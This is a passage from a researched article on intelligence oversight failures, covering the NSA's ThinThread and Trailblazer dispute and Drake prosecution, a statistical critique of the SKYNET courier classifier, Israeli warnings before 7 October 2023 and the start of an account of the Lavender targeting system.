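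On 21 June 2000 three security officers visited Postol's office unannounced and tried to get him to read a classified letter explaining the problem. He refused because he believed reading it would prevent him from criticizing the system in public, and he called the visit intimidation. GAO's report *DOD Officials Acted in Accordance With Executive Order for Addressing Security Classification* (2001) found that officials had followed the rules, and Postol acknowledged that someone might have released secrets by accident. But GAO checked only the procedure. Officials can follow every rule and still hinder technical debate, since anyone with a clearance now had to treat a public document as secret.

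The Committee on Government Reform's *National Missile Defense* records that two congressmen asked the Pentagon in 2004 why it had retroactively classified 50 recommendations from a critical DOT&E report. The committee had obtained the report in 2001, and members of Congress had discussed it openly since then. Postol also pressed MIT to investigate Lincoln Laboratory's part in the 1999 review, but the Pentagon delayed the inquiry for years by refusing to give the university's investigators access to the classified material.

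Schwartz continued her lawsuit without the Justice Department. *Congressman Berman and Senator Grassley Warn Ashcroft Against Misuse of State Secrets* (2003) announced that the two main sponsors of the modern False Claims Act had written to the attorney general about her case. According to Ghoshroy, a court had dismissed the lawsuit on national security grounds by December 2005. Schwartz had also sued Raytheon, and in *Schwartz v. Raytheon Co* (2005) a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of that suit because she had not shown that the parties could argue it without secret material. Such a dismissal leaves open whether the accusation is true. It also weakens the False Claims Act, which depends on insiders coming forward, because the contractors with the most secret work are the hardest to sue.

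People with clearances left the question open for reasons other than secrecy. Nichols already had TRW's software and the raw signals from the flight. Ghoshroy wrote that two Nichols scientists offered in 2001 to finish analyzing the $100 million test in a few weeks, probably for no more than $50,000. They would still have needed revised reference data from TRW, which Nichols later said it had requested several times and never received. The project office declined to pay for the work but said GAO could hire Nichols directly. According to Ghoshroy, a GAO lawyer objected that the agency had no authority to commission the work, and GAO did not pursue the offer.

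## Trailblazer and ThinThread: complaints about NSA analysis systems

Nira Schwartz sued over the missile software, and a court dismissed her case to protect secrets. Five people who thought the NSA was building the wrong system for analysing intercepted messages complained instead to the Department of Defense Inspector General, whose auditors had the clearances to read the files. The auditors largely agreed in a top-secret report, *Requirements for the TRAILBLAZER And THINTHREAD Systems* (2004). The public first saw it, heavily censored, in June 2011. By then the FBI had searched the homes of all five, and prosecutors had charged one of them under the Espionage Act.

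### Two plans for digital traffic

In the 1990s the NSA still relied largely on equipment for analogue signals, while the internet was producing far more digital traffic than its analysts could read. The Intercept's *Former CIA Analyst Sues Defense Department to Vindicate NSA Whistleblowers* (2017) traces the dispute to 1996, when Ed Loomis, a systems designer at the agency, began work on a prototype called GrandMaster. Its successor was ThinThread, which Loomis developed with Bill Binney, a senior technical official, and Kirk Wiebe, a senior analyst. They meant it to work in four steps:

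1. Collect the packets into which the internet divides messages, and reassemble them.
2. Search the metadata, the records of who contacted whom and when, for connections that suggest a foreign threat.
3. Encrypt data belonging to Americans, so that analysts do not see whose it is.
4. Pass the promising traffic to analysts and discard the rest.

The prototype cost about $3 million. Diane Roark, a Republican staffer on the House intelligence committee who oversaw the NSA, helped get the money.

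General Michael Hayden, who became the NSA's director in 1999, preferred a much larger programme and signed the charter for Trailblazer in March 2000. Trailblazer was meant to take in telephone as well as internet traffic, then sort, store and retrieve it for the whole agency, mostly with commercial technology. In his memoir, as quoted by the Cato Institute, Hayden called it "more a venture capital fund than a single program". The NSA did not expect a first working version until fiscal year 2009.

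In 2002 a group of companies led by the contractor SAIC won a $280 million contract to build a demonstration version of Trailblazer. Some of Hayden's senior officials had come from SAIC, which Loomis called "clearly an ethical problem". Those ties are a reason to examine the award closely, but they do not show that anyone steered the contract to SAIC.

### A prototype against a plan

No public record describes a test of the two systems side by side, and Trailblazer did not exist for most of the dispute. ThinThread, however, had handled real traffic. The emptywheel blog post *NSA Managers Modified or Supressed Studies on ThinThread and Trailblazer* quotes a Baltimore Sun report that ThinThread did well at every task in trials in 1998 and was far better than the NSA's existing system at finding threats in large amounts of data. The newspaper cited anonymous sources and gave no scores.

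The NSA first deployed the prototype in November 2000. An analyst who used it told the auditors that it gave him intelligence he could not get before. But Hayden wrote that in a trial at Yakima, an interception station in Washington State, the system took several months to train on a single target, then did little better than a human and produced too many false positives. His technical experts told him that parts of it were elegant but "it just wouldn't scale".

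Both accounts could be true. One analyst's new information shows that the system could find something, but not how much it missed or how often it was wrong. Hayden gave no error rates either. The system was meant to read what no human had time for, so matching a human would have been quite an achievement if it did not need constant help, but Hayden said it needed a lot of help.

His point about scale is harder to dismiss. As an invented example, suppose a filter wrongly flags one message in 100,000. At a station that handles ten million messages a day, it raises 100 false alarms a day, which a few analysts could check. At 200 such stations it raises 20,000, which would take 200 such teams. A good result at one site does not show that the NSA could have paid for enough analysts to check the false alarms from all its sites.

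The NSA's own test staff evaluated ThinThread from 1 to 18 March 2002. They found no technical issues that would prevent what was probably its wider use (the exact words are redacted). But it had no user manual, no programme plan and too few staff, and users had to know someone on the team to get help with a problem. It also had no clear specifications and no method for validating its results, so there was "no way to determine if the system was successful or if it failed". The testers called the missing documentation a serious risk to deployment, but they thought the team could add a measure of success later.

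This is the best evidence against ThinThread, but the testing came after the system's development had stopped. One of Hayden's subordinates had ended it in August 2001, three weeks before the 11 September attacks, and Binney, Loomis and Wiebe had retired at the end of October. Some of the gaps that the testers found may have resulted from the cancellation.

Trailblazer had a better test plan than ThinThread. The NSA's test office was to check the demonstration version against 29 criteria, and the Joint Interoperability Test Command, a Pentagon body outside the agency, was to assess it in operation. But these tests came years after the NSA had committed to Trailblazer. In July 2001, an outside study ordered by the House intelligence committee called the program poorly executed. The decision on whether to move to full development was due in December 2004 but slipped to about September 2005,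 partly because of technical problems.

### What the auditors found

Binney, Wiebe, Loomis and Roark sent their complaint to the inspector general's hotline in September 2002. They alleged that Trailblazer was wasting money and that the NSA had ignored solutions to urgent needs and modified or suppressed studies. Thomas Drake, a senior NSA manager who had taken charge of what was left of ThinThread, stayed at the agency and became the auditors' main source there.

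The audit ran from April 2003 to May 2004. The auditors read documents from the previous three years and interviewed NSA and contractor staff. They examined only how the NSA had acquired the two systems and did not review its management controls as a whole. They also did not use computer-processed data, so they do not seem to have measured either system's accuracy themselves.

The auditors' conclusions were still severe. *Why is Mattis Declaring War on Whistleblowers?* (Eddington, 2017) quotes a less censored copy of the audit, which calls ThinThread "a less costly and more capable solution" that was already "ready for deployment". Patrick Eddington, a former CIA analyst, had read the whole audit as a congressional aide and was suing the Pentagon to release more of it, so he is well informed but not neutral. POGO, the watchdog group that obtained the first public copy, quotes the finding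 on Trailblazer in *Inspector General's Report Backs NSA Whistleblower's Allegations of Waste*: the NSA "may be developing" a less capable system that would "take longer and cost significantly more".

The auditors firmly concluded that the NSA was using its resources inefficiently, but were tentative about how Trailblazer would turn out. It is unclear how ThinThread could be ready for deployment if nobody could tell whether it worked. Improvements after March 2002 might explain this, but the passages that would confirm it are still secret.

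The criticism of how the NSA chose between the systems is stronger, because it does not depend on which one was better. Pentagon rules required programmes to examine several approaches before choosing one. According to the Cato Institute, the auditors found that managers had deliberately left ThinThread out of the alternatives. Eddington adds that Hayden ignored several internal reviews that favoured ThinThread, and delayed deploying it at sites where Congress had told him to.

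Many of the people the auditors interviewed asked for anonymity "for fear of management reprisal". When the NSA asked for the source of the claim that studies had been modified or suppressed, the auditors said they had supporting documents but had promised to protect their sources. emptywheel takes this as confirmation that managers hid unfavourable results. The claim is more than a bare allegation, but no outsider has seen the documents or knows which studies they concern.

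### The NSA's reply

The NSA told the auditors that their draft left out significant information and contained wrong or misleading statements. Its director wrote that the world's most advanced experts in the field had assessed the situation and were confident in the agency's approach. The NSA rejected two of the six recommendations and accepted the other four in part. It also asked the auditors to stress that it valued ThinThread's capability.

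One recommendation was for an independent assessment of Trailblazer. The NSA office that ran the agency's large programmes took the lead in choosing the assessment team. The agency had agreed to the recommendation, with comments, but six months later, in February 2005, the assessment had not begun.

Hayden also wrote that NSA lawyers had told ThinThread's supporters that no system could legally do what ThinThread did with Americans' data, because encrypting the data did not make it lawful to collect. The Cato Institute says the agency's lawyers told the auditors otherwise. According to The Intercept, after the September 11 attacks the NSA used parts of ThinThread's analysis software, without the privacy protections, in its warrantless surveillance programme, Stellar Wind.

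He also objected to technicians "going outside the chain of command" to lobby Roark, a congressional staffer, against decisions they had failed to change internally. A general would naturally see it that way, but Roark's job was to oversee the NSA, and she could hardly do that if the staff told her only what their director approved.

Trailblazer failed, and the NSA abandoned it in 2006. The agency's inspector general found "inadequate management and oversight" of the contractors, according to The Vindicator's *Report criticizes project's oversight*. In The Hill's *State sanctioned secrecy* (2020), Eddington reports that the NSA spent at least $696 million on Trailblazer between October 2001 and September 2005 and got one failed prototype. His lawsuit forced the agency to disclose the figure.

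The complainants were therefore right to doubt Trailblazer, but its failure is little evidence of how ThinThread would have performed across the whole agency. They also believe that ThinThread could have prevented the 11 September attacks. Drake says that when staff ran it on an NSA database afterwards, it found evidence of the plot that other systems had missed, and that managers suppressed the study. Nobody has published that study. Even if Drake's account is accurate, the staff already knew about the attacks and were looking for signs of them, which is much easier than noticing the same signs in August 2001.

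### The searches and the prosecution

The group talked about going to the press, but only Drake did. Without telling the others, he spoke to a Baltimore Sun reporter about waste and mismanagement at the NSA.

On 26 July 2007 FBI agents searched the homes of Binney, Wiebe, Loomis and Roark, and that November they searched Drake's. The agents were looking for whoever had told the *New York Times* about the warrantless surveillance. Prosecutors never charged the first four, nor did they charge Drake with that leak.

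In April 2010 a grand jury indicted Drake on ten counts, five of them under the Espionage Act. CBS News (2011) reported that the government accused him of giving a reporter highly classified documents, but the Espionage Act counts were for keeping documents without authority. According to POGO, most of those counts concerned papers related to his help to the auditors. Emptywheel's *Did Thomas Drake Include Privacy Concerns in His Complaints* notes that the judge was willing to admit the material Drake had given the inspector general, but not a formal whistleblower defence, which Drake was not seeking.

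The government was unwilling to show classified material in court, and in June 2011 prosecutors dropped the felony charges. Drake entered a guilty plea to one misdemeanour, exceeding his authorized use of a computer, and the judge gave him a year's probation and community service. His government career was over, and he went to work in an Apple store.

The prosecution proved nothing against Drake beyond what he admitted in his plea. The collapse of the case did not establish that the documents were harmless or that officials had prosecuted him in revenge for the audit. But William Leonard, a former head of the government office that oversees classification, complained that officials had wrongly classified one of the documents and then justified the classification with a "factually incorrect" claim. The Federation of American Scientists' *Classification Complaint Arising from Thomas Drake Case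 Dismissed* reports that the office rejected his complaint.

The inspector general's office also came under suspicion. Drake complained to the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates retaliation against federal employees. Eddington writes that the Office of Special Counsel concluded in 2016 that staff of the Pentagon inspector general had destroyed evidence during the prosecution. The Intercept instead describes a finding that the Justice Department may have destroyed evidence that could have helped Drake. In June 2017 Drake said he had heard nothing more.

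The complaint reached investigators despite classification, but secrecy law made their conclusions much easier to ignore. A 1959 law lets the NSA withhold almost anything about its activities, classified or not, so the agency could decide how much of the audit of its work the public read. Eddington counted 80 paragraphs marked unclassified among the roughly 100 missing from the 2011 release.

### Where intelligence staff can complain

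Anyone in an intelligence agency can report waste or fraud to an inspector general, as the four did in 2002. To take a classified problem to Congress, staff and contractors can use a procedure set up by the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998:

1. The employee reports an "urgent concern" to the inspector general. This can be a serious problem in how an agency funds or runs a secret activity, but not a difference of opinion about public policy.
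2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible, and sends it to the head of the agency.
3. The head of the agency has seven days to forward it to the congressional intelligence committees.
4. If the inspector general does not find it credible or passes it on inaccurately, the employee may approach the committees directly, but must first notify the head of the agency and follow instructions on how to do so securely.

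No step of the complaint process allows an employee to give classified information to the press, and the Espionage Act has no exception for disclosures in the public interest.

Despite its name, the 1998 law did not forbid retaliation. President Obama prohibited it by directive in 2012, covering security clearances as well as jobs. Congress put similar protections into law in 2014 and extended them to intelligence contractors in 2018. Someone who has used up an agency's own procedures can ask a panel of three inspectors general to review the case, but the panel can only recommend a remedy.

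In May 2016 a panel concluded that George Ellard, the NSA's inspector general, had retaliated against a whistleblower. The NSA's director decided to fire him, but the final decision belonged to the Secretary of Defense. In July 2017 the Pentagon confirmed that Ellard still worked at the agency.

Most other federal employees can take a retaliation claim to the Office of Special Counsel, then to an independent board and a federal appeals court. Someone who reports fraud at a publicly traded company can go to the Labor Department and then sue. Intelligence staff have to rely mainly on officials of the executive branch, the branch they are complaining about.

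Those officials lost some of their independence in 2025. In January President Trump fired more than a dozen inspectors general, including the Pentagon's, Robert Storch, who had replaced Ellard at the NSA. A federal judge ruled in September that the firings were unlawful because Trump had not given Congress the required 30 days' notice and reasons. She did not reinstate the inspectors general. Days later Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an overhaul of the Pentagon's complaints system and promised "no more anonymous complaints". Many of the NSA staff who spoke to the auditors about Trailblazer had done so only on condition of anonymity.

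## SKYNET: an NSA classifier tested on very few known couriers

Neither side in the ThinThread dispute published error rates. Error rates are public for a later NSA system, SKYNET, which the agency used to look for people in Pakistan who carried messages for al-Qaeda's leaders. Analysts reported the rates in slides that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave to journalists.

The agency had good reason to look for couriers. According to The Intercept, which published the slides in May 2015, the CIA had used calling patterns to track the courier who led it to Osama bin Laden's hiding place.

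### Phones that behave like a courier's

The main set of slides, the NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), dates from June 2012. The analysts had a "handful" of phones they believed couriers used, and wanted to find others used in similar ways. They searched about 55 million "selectors" (identifiers such as phone numbers) that had appeared in Pakistan but never outside Pakistan and Afghanistan. One person can have several phones or SIM cards, so the selectors probably belonged to fewer than 55 million people.

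The records showed where a phone had been and when it made or received calls, but not what anyone said. According to a second set of slides that The Intercept published, the records came from major Pakistani phone companies. The slides list behaviour that analysts considered suspicious, such as receiving calls but never making any, swapping SIM cards or handsets often, and travelling regularly between Peshawar and Lahore. For the courier search, the analysts deliberately did not trace the contacts of known suspects, so the program could in principle find a courier who had never called any of them.

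They described each selector with 80 measurements, called features. Their first program averaged the features of the known couriers and scored other phones by how close they came to that average. Their second, a random forest, did much better. A random forest usually works like this:

1. The program draws a random sample of phones that people have already labelled "courier" or "not courier".
2. From this sample it builds a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that separates the two groups. One question might be whether the phone used more than 30 masts in a week. The program can choose only from a random selection of the features.
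3. It repeats this many times with new samples, so the trees differ.
4. To score a new phone, it counts how many trees vote "courier".

A single decision tree tends to overfit, meaning that it fits accidental details of its training examples. *Catch Me If You Can* (2020), which used random forests to recognize computer programs from the power they draw, explains that combining many trees reduces overfitting.

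### A test with seven couriers

The analysts had seven known courier phones. They hid one, trained the program on the other six and a random set of Pakistani phones, and checked how highly it scored the hidden one. They repeated this for each of the seven. For comparison, they used 100,000 random selectors and assumed that none belonged to a courier.

The miss rate is the share of couriers that the program fails to flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of other phones that it flags. Lowering the score needed for a flag catches more couriers but causes more false alarms. The analysts reported the false-alarm rate when the score was set so that the program missed half the couriers. They also ran the program on all 55 million selectors and counted how many of the highest scorers were "tasked", meaning that the NSA had already chosen them for surveillance.

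| Method | False-alarm rate at 50% missed | Tasked selectors in top 100 | Tasked selectors in top 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 0.13 expected | 0.64 expected |
| Closeness to the average courier, all features | 20% | Not given | Not given |
| Random forest, seven couriers | 0.18% | 1 | 5 |
| Random forest, seven couriers plus extra examples | 0.008% | 6 | 21 |

To get the extra examples, the analysts searched NSA reports for the word "courier" and kept the mobile numbers whose travel looked "interesting".

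The NSA analysts did some of this well. Early experiments with the averaging method gave error rates of 10 to 20 percent. The analysts then ran a harder test, comparing the couriers with phones that had stayed in the region, and reported that performance was much worse.

But seven phones are too few to support a figure as precise as 0.008 percent. A program cannot miss exactly half of seven, so the result depended on where one or two couriers ranked. If it found four of the seven, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the share of all couriers it would find runs from about 18 to 90 percent. The false-alarm rate was also based on very few cases, since 0.008 percent of 100,000 phones is eight.

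With 80 features, coincidences were likely. Seven unrelated phones will all fall in the same half of the population on about one feature in 64, so on average slightly more than one of the 80 would seem typical of couriers by chance. Hiding one courier at a time partly guards against this, because a coincidence among six often won't extend to the seventh. It works less well if the seven phones belonged to people who travelled together, or if one person used two of them.

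The analysts also scored how high the hidden couriers ranked. A courier ranked first counts as 1, second as 1/2 and tenth as 1/10, and the score is the average. The forest trained on seven couriers scored 1/9.9. Two couriers in second and fifth place could produce that score even if the other five ranked in the thousands. With the extra examples, false alarms fell but the ranking score worsened to 1/14. The analysts' last slide gave the lower false-alarm rate and a ranking score of about 1/10, although the two figures came from different versions of the program.

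The 21 tasked selectors in the top 500 convinced the analysts that they were "on the right track". Chance would produce far fewer, but a tasked phone doesn't necessarily belong to a courier. The part of the list that The Intercept could read included members of Pakistan's own intelligence service and someone described only as "Sikh Extremist". The extra training examples came from NSA reports, so many of those phones were probably tasked already. The slides don't show whether the analysts removed them from the ranking. If they didn't, the program got credit for finding phones it had trained on.

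### Applying the error rates to 55 million phones

Among 55 million phones, a false-alarm rate of 0.18 percent produces 99,000 wrong flags, and a rate of 0.008 percent produces 4,400.

The share of flagged phones that belong to couriers also depends on the base rate, which nobody knows. If there were 100 courier phones, or one in 550,000, the program would find half of them. At the higher false-alarm rate, it would also flag 99,000 other phones, so the share would be 50 ÷ (50 + 99,000), or about 0.05 percent. The table also shows the result for 1,000 courier phones, or one in 55,000.

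| Assumed courier phones | False-alarm rate | Couriers flagged | Others flagged | Couriers as a share of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.18% | 50 | 99,000 | 0.05% (1 in 2,000) |
| 1,000 | 0.18% | 500 | 99,000 | 0.5% (1 in 200) |
| 100 | 0.008% | 50 | 4,400 | 1.1% (1 in 90) |
| 1,000 | 0.008% | 500 | 4,400 | 10% (1 in 10) |

At the lower false-alarm rate, half the flags would be right only if there were 8,800 courier phones. A false-alarm rate is different from the error rate among the people flagged, which was reported as 10 percent for Israel's Lavender system. In the table, the error rate among those flagged runs from about 90 percent to more than 99.9 percent.

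The output could still be useful. If one flagged phone in 90 belongs to a courier, an analyst who investigates a flagged phone is about 6,000 times more likely to find a courier than one who picks a phone at random. The analyst could also look only at the few hundred top-ranked phones. But the output would be a terrible list of people to arrest or kill. The security technologist Bruce Schneier made a similar point in *How to Not Catch Terrorists* (2007). He argued that false alarms are tolerable in detecting credit card fraud because each leads only to a phone call to the cardholder, but that terrorist plots are so rare that even an unrealistically accurate detector would raise an overwhelming number of false alarms for each real plot.

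### The journalist near the top of the list

The analysts illustrated their results with the phone that scored highest among those that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore. It probably belonged to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The slide labelled him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, gave his terrorism watch list number, and noted that he worked for Al Jazeera.

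Zaidan "absolutely" denied belonging to either group. He had interviewed bin Laden several times, and al-Qaeda had sent him bin Laden's tapes. The Intercept quotes a letter found in bin Laden's compound, in which bin Laden told his deputies to get Zaidan's questions for a documentary but stay out of the details of how it was run, as one would with a reporter rather than a subordinate.

The program may have measured Zaidan's behaviour correctly. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2015) pointed out that reporters in Pakistan routinely interview militants. To do so, they have to travel to where the militants are. The analysts had trained the program to tell couriers from random Pakistanis, most of whom travel much less, so it had little chance to learn how couriers differ from journalists, traders or aid workers who travel the same routes.

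Zaidan already had a watch-list number, so SKYNET probably did not discover him. The blog emptywheel describes him as "reidentified". His case is therefore weaker evidence that the program worked. An analyst who sees a high score and a watch-list entry may treat each as support for the other, but if the entry is wrong, the analyst has counted a false positive as a success. The slides contain no evidence for the entry. Verhelst, Stannat and Mecacci (2020), in *Machine Learning Against Terrorism*, warn that US watch lists contain many people wrongly labelled as threats, and that programs trained on them will repeat those mistakes.

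### Patrick Ball's criticism

In 2016 Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, criticized the test in an interview with Ars Technica. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* quotes his objection that there were "very few 'known terrorists'" to train and test on. He added that if the NSA had used the same records for both, its assessment was worthless. The usual practice is to hold some records back for testing. Without that, he said in a passage quoted by ZME Science, the assessment would be "ridiculously optimistic".

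The slides show that the analysts did hold back each courier, so Ball's second objection does not apply to the couriers. It may apply to the ordinary phones, because the slides don't make clear whether the analysts trained on some of the 100,000 and tested on others. If they tested the program on phones it had already learned were innocent, it would have raised too few false alarms. Ball's objection to the small number of couriers holds either way.

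The assumption that the random phones all belonged to innocent people probably did little harm. Any real couriers among the owners would have made the false-alarm rate look slightly too high.

### Whether anyone died because of it

Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* makes a much stronger claim than Ball's statistical objections, but no public evidence ties SKYNET's output to a drone strike. The NSA analysts called their results preliminary and wrote that the number of tasked selectors near the top was "hopefully indicative" of good performance in real use. In the second set of slides, the courier models are one item in a long list of analyses, and a "human in the loop" evaluates the travel reports and decides which matter most.

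The death toll from drone strikes is also too low to fit automatic killing. Popular Science reports that American strikes in Pakistan had killed 3,994 people since 2004, far fewer than the 99,000 false positives, and some of those strikes came years before the test.

SKYNET could still have played a smaller role. Other documents from Snowden showed that the government often identified drone targets partly by analysing metadata and tracking phones. Michael Hayden, who had run the NSA during the ThinThread dispute, said in 2014, "we kill people based on metadata." A lead from SKYNET could have drawn attention to someone the military later killed, and human reviewers might not have caught a mistaken lead if they relied on the same watch list. The NSA refused to answer The Intercept's questions about how it used the results.

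Zaidan sued, alleging that SKYNET had put him on the government's "Kill List" of people it might target. The government argued that he could not rely on a classified document, even one anyone could read online. In 2018 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected that argument but dismissed his claim, partly because he had not alleged that the United States had targeted anyone on the SKYNET list. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. District Court Holds U.S. Citizen Can Challenge His Inclusion* (2018) summarizes the court's reasoning that being in an intelligence database does not imply being on the Kill List.

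The court ruled on what Zaidan could plausibly allege, not on what the government had done. Because the list was secret, he could hardly name other people on it. His co-plaintiff, the American journalist Bilal Abdul Kareem, described five near misses in Syria, and the court let part of his case continue. When Kareem asked for evidence, the government invoked the state secrets privilege, according to a summary of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Zaidan v. Trump* (2019).

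### What an outside statistician could have fixed

The NSA, which now tests other organizations' frontier models, seems to have let SKYNET's builders score their own work. There is no public record of an independent test or of anyone inside objecting. A statistician with a clearance could have asked them to:

- report how uncertain a result based on seven phones is;
- keep the ordinary phones used for training out of the test;
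- compare couriers with other people who travel for work;
- stop choosing extra examples for their "interesting" travel, which made the program's task easier;
- pick flagged phones at random and find out who owned them.

The last of these would have helped most, because it directly measures how often a flag is right. If the true share were one in 90, investigating 100 flagged phones would turn up about one courier, and the analysts would have known roughly how few of the phones on their list belonged to couriers.

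This advice was already public. The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) concluded that identifying terrorists automatically through data mining was "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal". The committee found little evidence that anyone had effectively evaluated existing programmes, and recommended evaluating every programme, "whether classified or unclassified", before using it. Nextgov's *Data tools outstrip laws, policies* (2008) noted that the committee had examined only unclassified programmes, so it could not know how well the NSA tested its own.

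A year later JASON, a group of scientists who advise the Pentagon, rejected the argument that an urgent threat justified suspending normal scientific testing. JASON's *Rare Events* (2009) dealt with catastrophic attacks that had almost no precedent. The NSA's analysts were better placed because they had at least seven known couriers as examples.

The second set of slides names MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Harvard as partners, so lack of expertise is not an obvious excuse. Researchers who publish their work also test programs on too few cases and choose flattering measures, but their critics can ask for the data. Ball was working from leaked slides, so he had to begin his objection with "if". Secrecy also kept Zaidan from contesting his label, and people who knew his work from correcting it. Peter Bergen, a journalist who had also interviewed bin Laden, called Zaidan "a first class journalist".

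Even a careful test would have left other problems. The NSA could train only on couriers it had already identified, who may have been careless. Others could change their habits or leave their phones at home. Verhelst and colleagues argue that programs with many features need many more examples, which agencies cannot easily get because each example must be a terrorist they have already identified. Their argument is strongest for lone attackers, who have little in common. Couriers for one organization probably resemble one another more, which would make them easier to find.

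The low base rate is harder to overcome. Suppose there were 100 courier phones and the program found 50. For at least half its flags to be right, it could wrongly flag no more than 50 other phones, a false-alarm rate of about one in 1.1 million. A test on 100,000 phones is much too small to measure a rate that low.

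## Israeli military intelligence: the Lavender system and the warnings before 7 October 2023

Unit 8200 intercepts communications for Israeli military intelligence, much as the NSA does for the United States. In 2023 one of its analysts warned that Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled Gaza, was training to invade Israel, and an officer dismissed the idea. On 7 October that year, Hamas-led gunmen killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and took 251 hostages. Anonymous intelligence officers said that in the war that followed, the army used a program called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants, and that it adopted the program's results after checking a few hundred of them.

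The evidence on the warnings is much firmer than the evidence on Lavender. The army has investigated how it missed the attack and admitted serious failures, but it denies most of what the officers have said about the program.

### Jericho Wall

Hamas began discussing a large attack after its 2014 war with Israel, according to DW's account of the army's findings. Yahya Sinwar, who became its leader in Gaza in 2017, did most of the planning. The plan was for Hamas fighters to surprise the Gaza Division, the Israeli force stationed around the territory, and take hostages. Hamas considered attacking in May 2021, when Israeli intelligence did not yet know about the plan. By 2022 intelligence officers had a version of it, which they called "Jericho Wall".

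On 27 July 2022, at a classified meeting of the General Staff, the head of the army's operations division, Yaron Finkelman, ordered preparations for a war based on the plan. Ynet reports that nothing came of the order. Finkelman also thought that Hamas might surprise Israel by disguising its attack as a drill. That possibility made Hamas's exercises hard to interpret, because an analyst used to frequent drills may mistake a real attack for another drill.

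A non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200, known publicly as W, took the exercises more seriously than any other analyst. According to The Jerusalem Post's *High Court clears publication of identity of Gaza Division intelligence officer*, she told the Gaza Division's intelligence officer that Hamas was preparing for a raid and that the plan was operational. He called it a "completely imaginary scenario". At the end of September 2023 she noticed unusual activity and contacted the division again. He replied that a raid was unlikely and put off discussing it until after the week-long festival of Sukkot, which ended the day before Hamas attacked.

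The soldiers who watched the border fence on camera, most of them young women doing national service, saw some of the preparations. After the attack, survivors among them told Israeli news organizations that they had reported fighters practising assaults on mock-ups of Israeli positions, and that commanders had dismissed their reports. Hindsight can make memories more definite, but many of the observers gave similar accounts.

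The officers who dismissed the warnings believed that Hamas was deterred and wanted calm, partly because it had stayed out of Israel's short conflicts with Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group in Gaza, in August 2022 and May 2023. They also thought Hamas could not carry out the plan. Militia training is rarely followed by war, so drills alone would have been weak evidence of an attack. But W. claimed more specifically that Hamas was rehearsing a particular plan, and the division could have checked this by comparing the drills with the document step by step. It also could have put more troops on the fence over the holiday without being sure that she was right.

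Herzi Halevi, who became the army's chief of staff in January 2023, was also unaware of the Jericho Wall plan until two weeks into the war, according to JNS. This is hard to reconcile with the General Staff meeting of July 2022, unless those who knew about the plan assumed he did too.

### A unit that argues the opposite

Egypt and Syria had surprised Israel in a similar way in October 1973. Israeli analysts believed Egypt would not attack until it could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt, so they explained away the troops massing on the borders. A junior intelligence officer, Lieutenant Binyamin Siman-Tov, wrote that Egypt's military exercise was a cover for war, but his superior did not pass on his warning.

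After that war, military intelligence set up a unit called Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase meaning roughly "the opposite is more likely". The unit is the source of the popular story of the "10th man", who has to disagree whenever nine colleagues agree. Majumdar and colleagues describe that story as somewhat fictionalized. The unit is a small group of experienced officers who criticize other analysts' assessments and write papers arguing the opposite. They can send these papers directly to the head of military intelligence and to senior decision makers, so a middle manager cannot block them the way Siman-Tov's superior blocked his.

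Israeli press reports after the attack said that the unit had warned in the weeks beforehand against assuming that Hamas was deterred. The unit's papers are secret, so it is unclear whether it drew on W.'s evidence or argued from general principles. If the reports are right, the unit gave the kind of warning its founders intended, but the warning had no effect.

Everyone knows that a permanent devil's advocate's job is to disagree, so its disagreement conveys almost no information, and busy commanders can ignore it without reading the argument. This weakness resembles the problem with the KGB's eager officers. Nobody had ordered W. to object, so her objection should have been more informative than a devil's advocate's.

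### The army investigates itself

The army published its first findings in February 2025. According to the Center for Israel Education (2025), they included overreliance on technological surveillance and a lack of critical internal review of estimates. Yet the army had kept a unit for that kind of review for about fifty years.

Halevi's successor, Eyal Zamir, had a panel under a retired general, Sami Turgeman, check the quality of the investigations. Lappin reports in JNS that the panel, whose conclusions the army released in November 2025, surveyed 25 inquiries and named six main causes, including a "lack of engagement" with Jericho Wall. According to All Israel News, other criticisms were that uniformity of opinion had reduced the number of reports, that critical information had not reached the top of the General Staff, and that officers had ignored Unit 8200's reports about Hamas's exercises.

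The panel concluded that commanders had investigated themselves honestly. But according to Israel National News, it also found that two years after the attack, nobody had adequately examined how the army handled its intelligence reports or the Jericho Wall plan, the two subjects on which W. had been right.

Zamir gave the Jericho Wall inquiry to another retired general, Roni Numa, who discussed it publicly in July 2026. Israel National News quoted him as saying, "We failed to realize that we did not understand Hamas." He was shocked that serious people in the intelligence units had believed speech-to-text software could replace listeners who knew Arabic and the culture. Even an accurate transcript may not show whether the speaker was boasting, joking or giving an order.

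All these inquiries were internal. Michigan Public's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025) noted that Turgeman's panel did not examine political leaders or other security agencies, and that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu resisted a wider commission of inquiry. The army eventually acted against some of its officers. In September 2026 it confirmed that it had released from military service the intelligence officer who had dismissed W.'s warnings.

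### How Lavender reportedly marked people

Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. He interviewed six intelligence officers who had served in the war and had first-hand involvement with the use of AI to find targets. By their account, the system worked roughly like this:

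1. Its developers gave it data on people whom the army already believed to be members of the military wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad.
2. The program learned which features these people shared. Examples include belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, or often changing phones or addresses.
3. It looked for those features in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave each person a score from 1 to 100.
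4. Officers chose a threshold, and the program marked everyone above it as a suspected militant.

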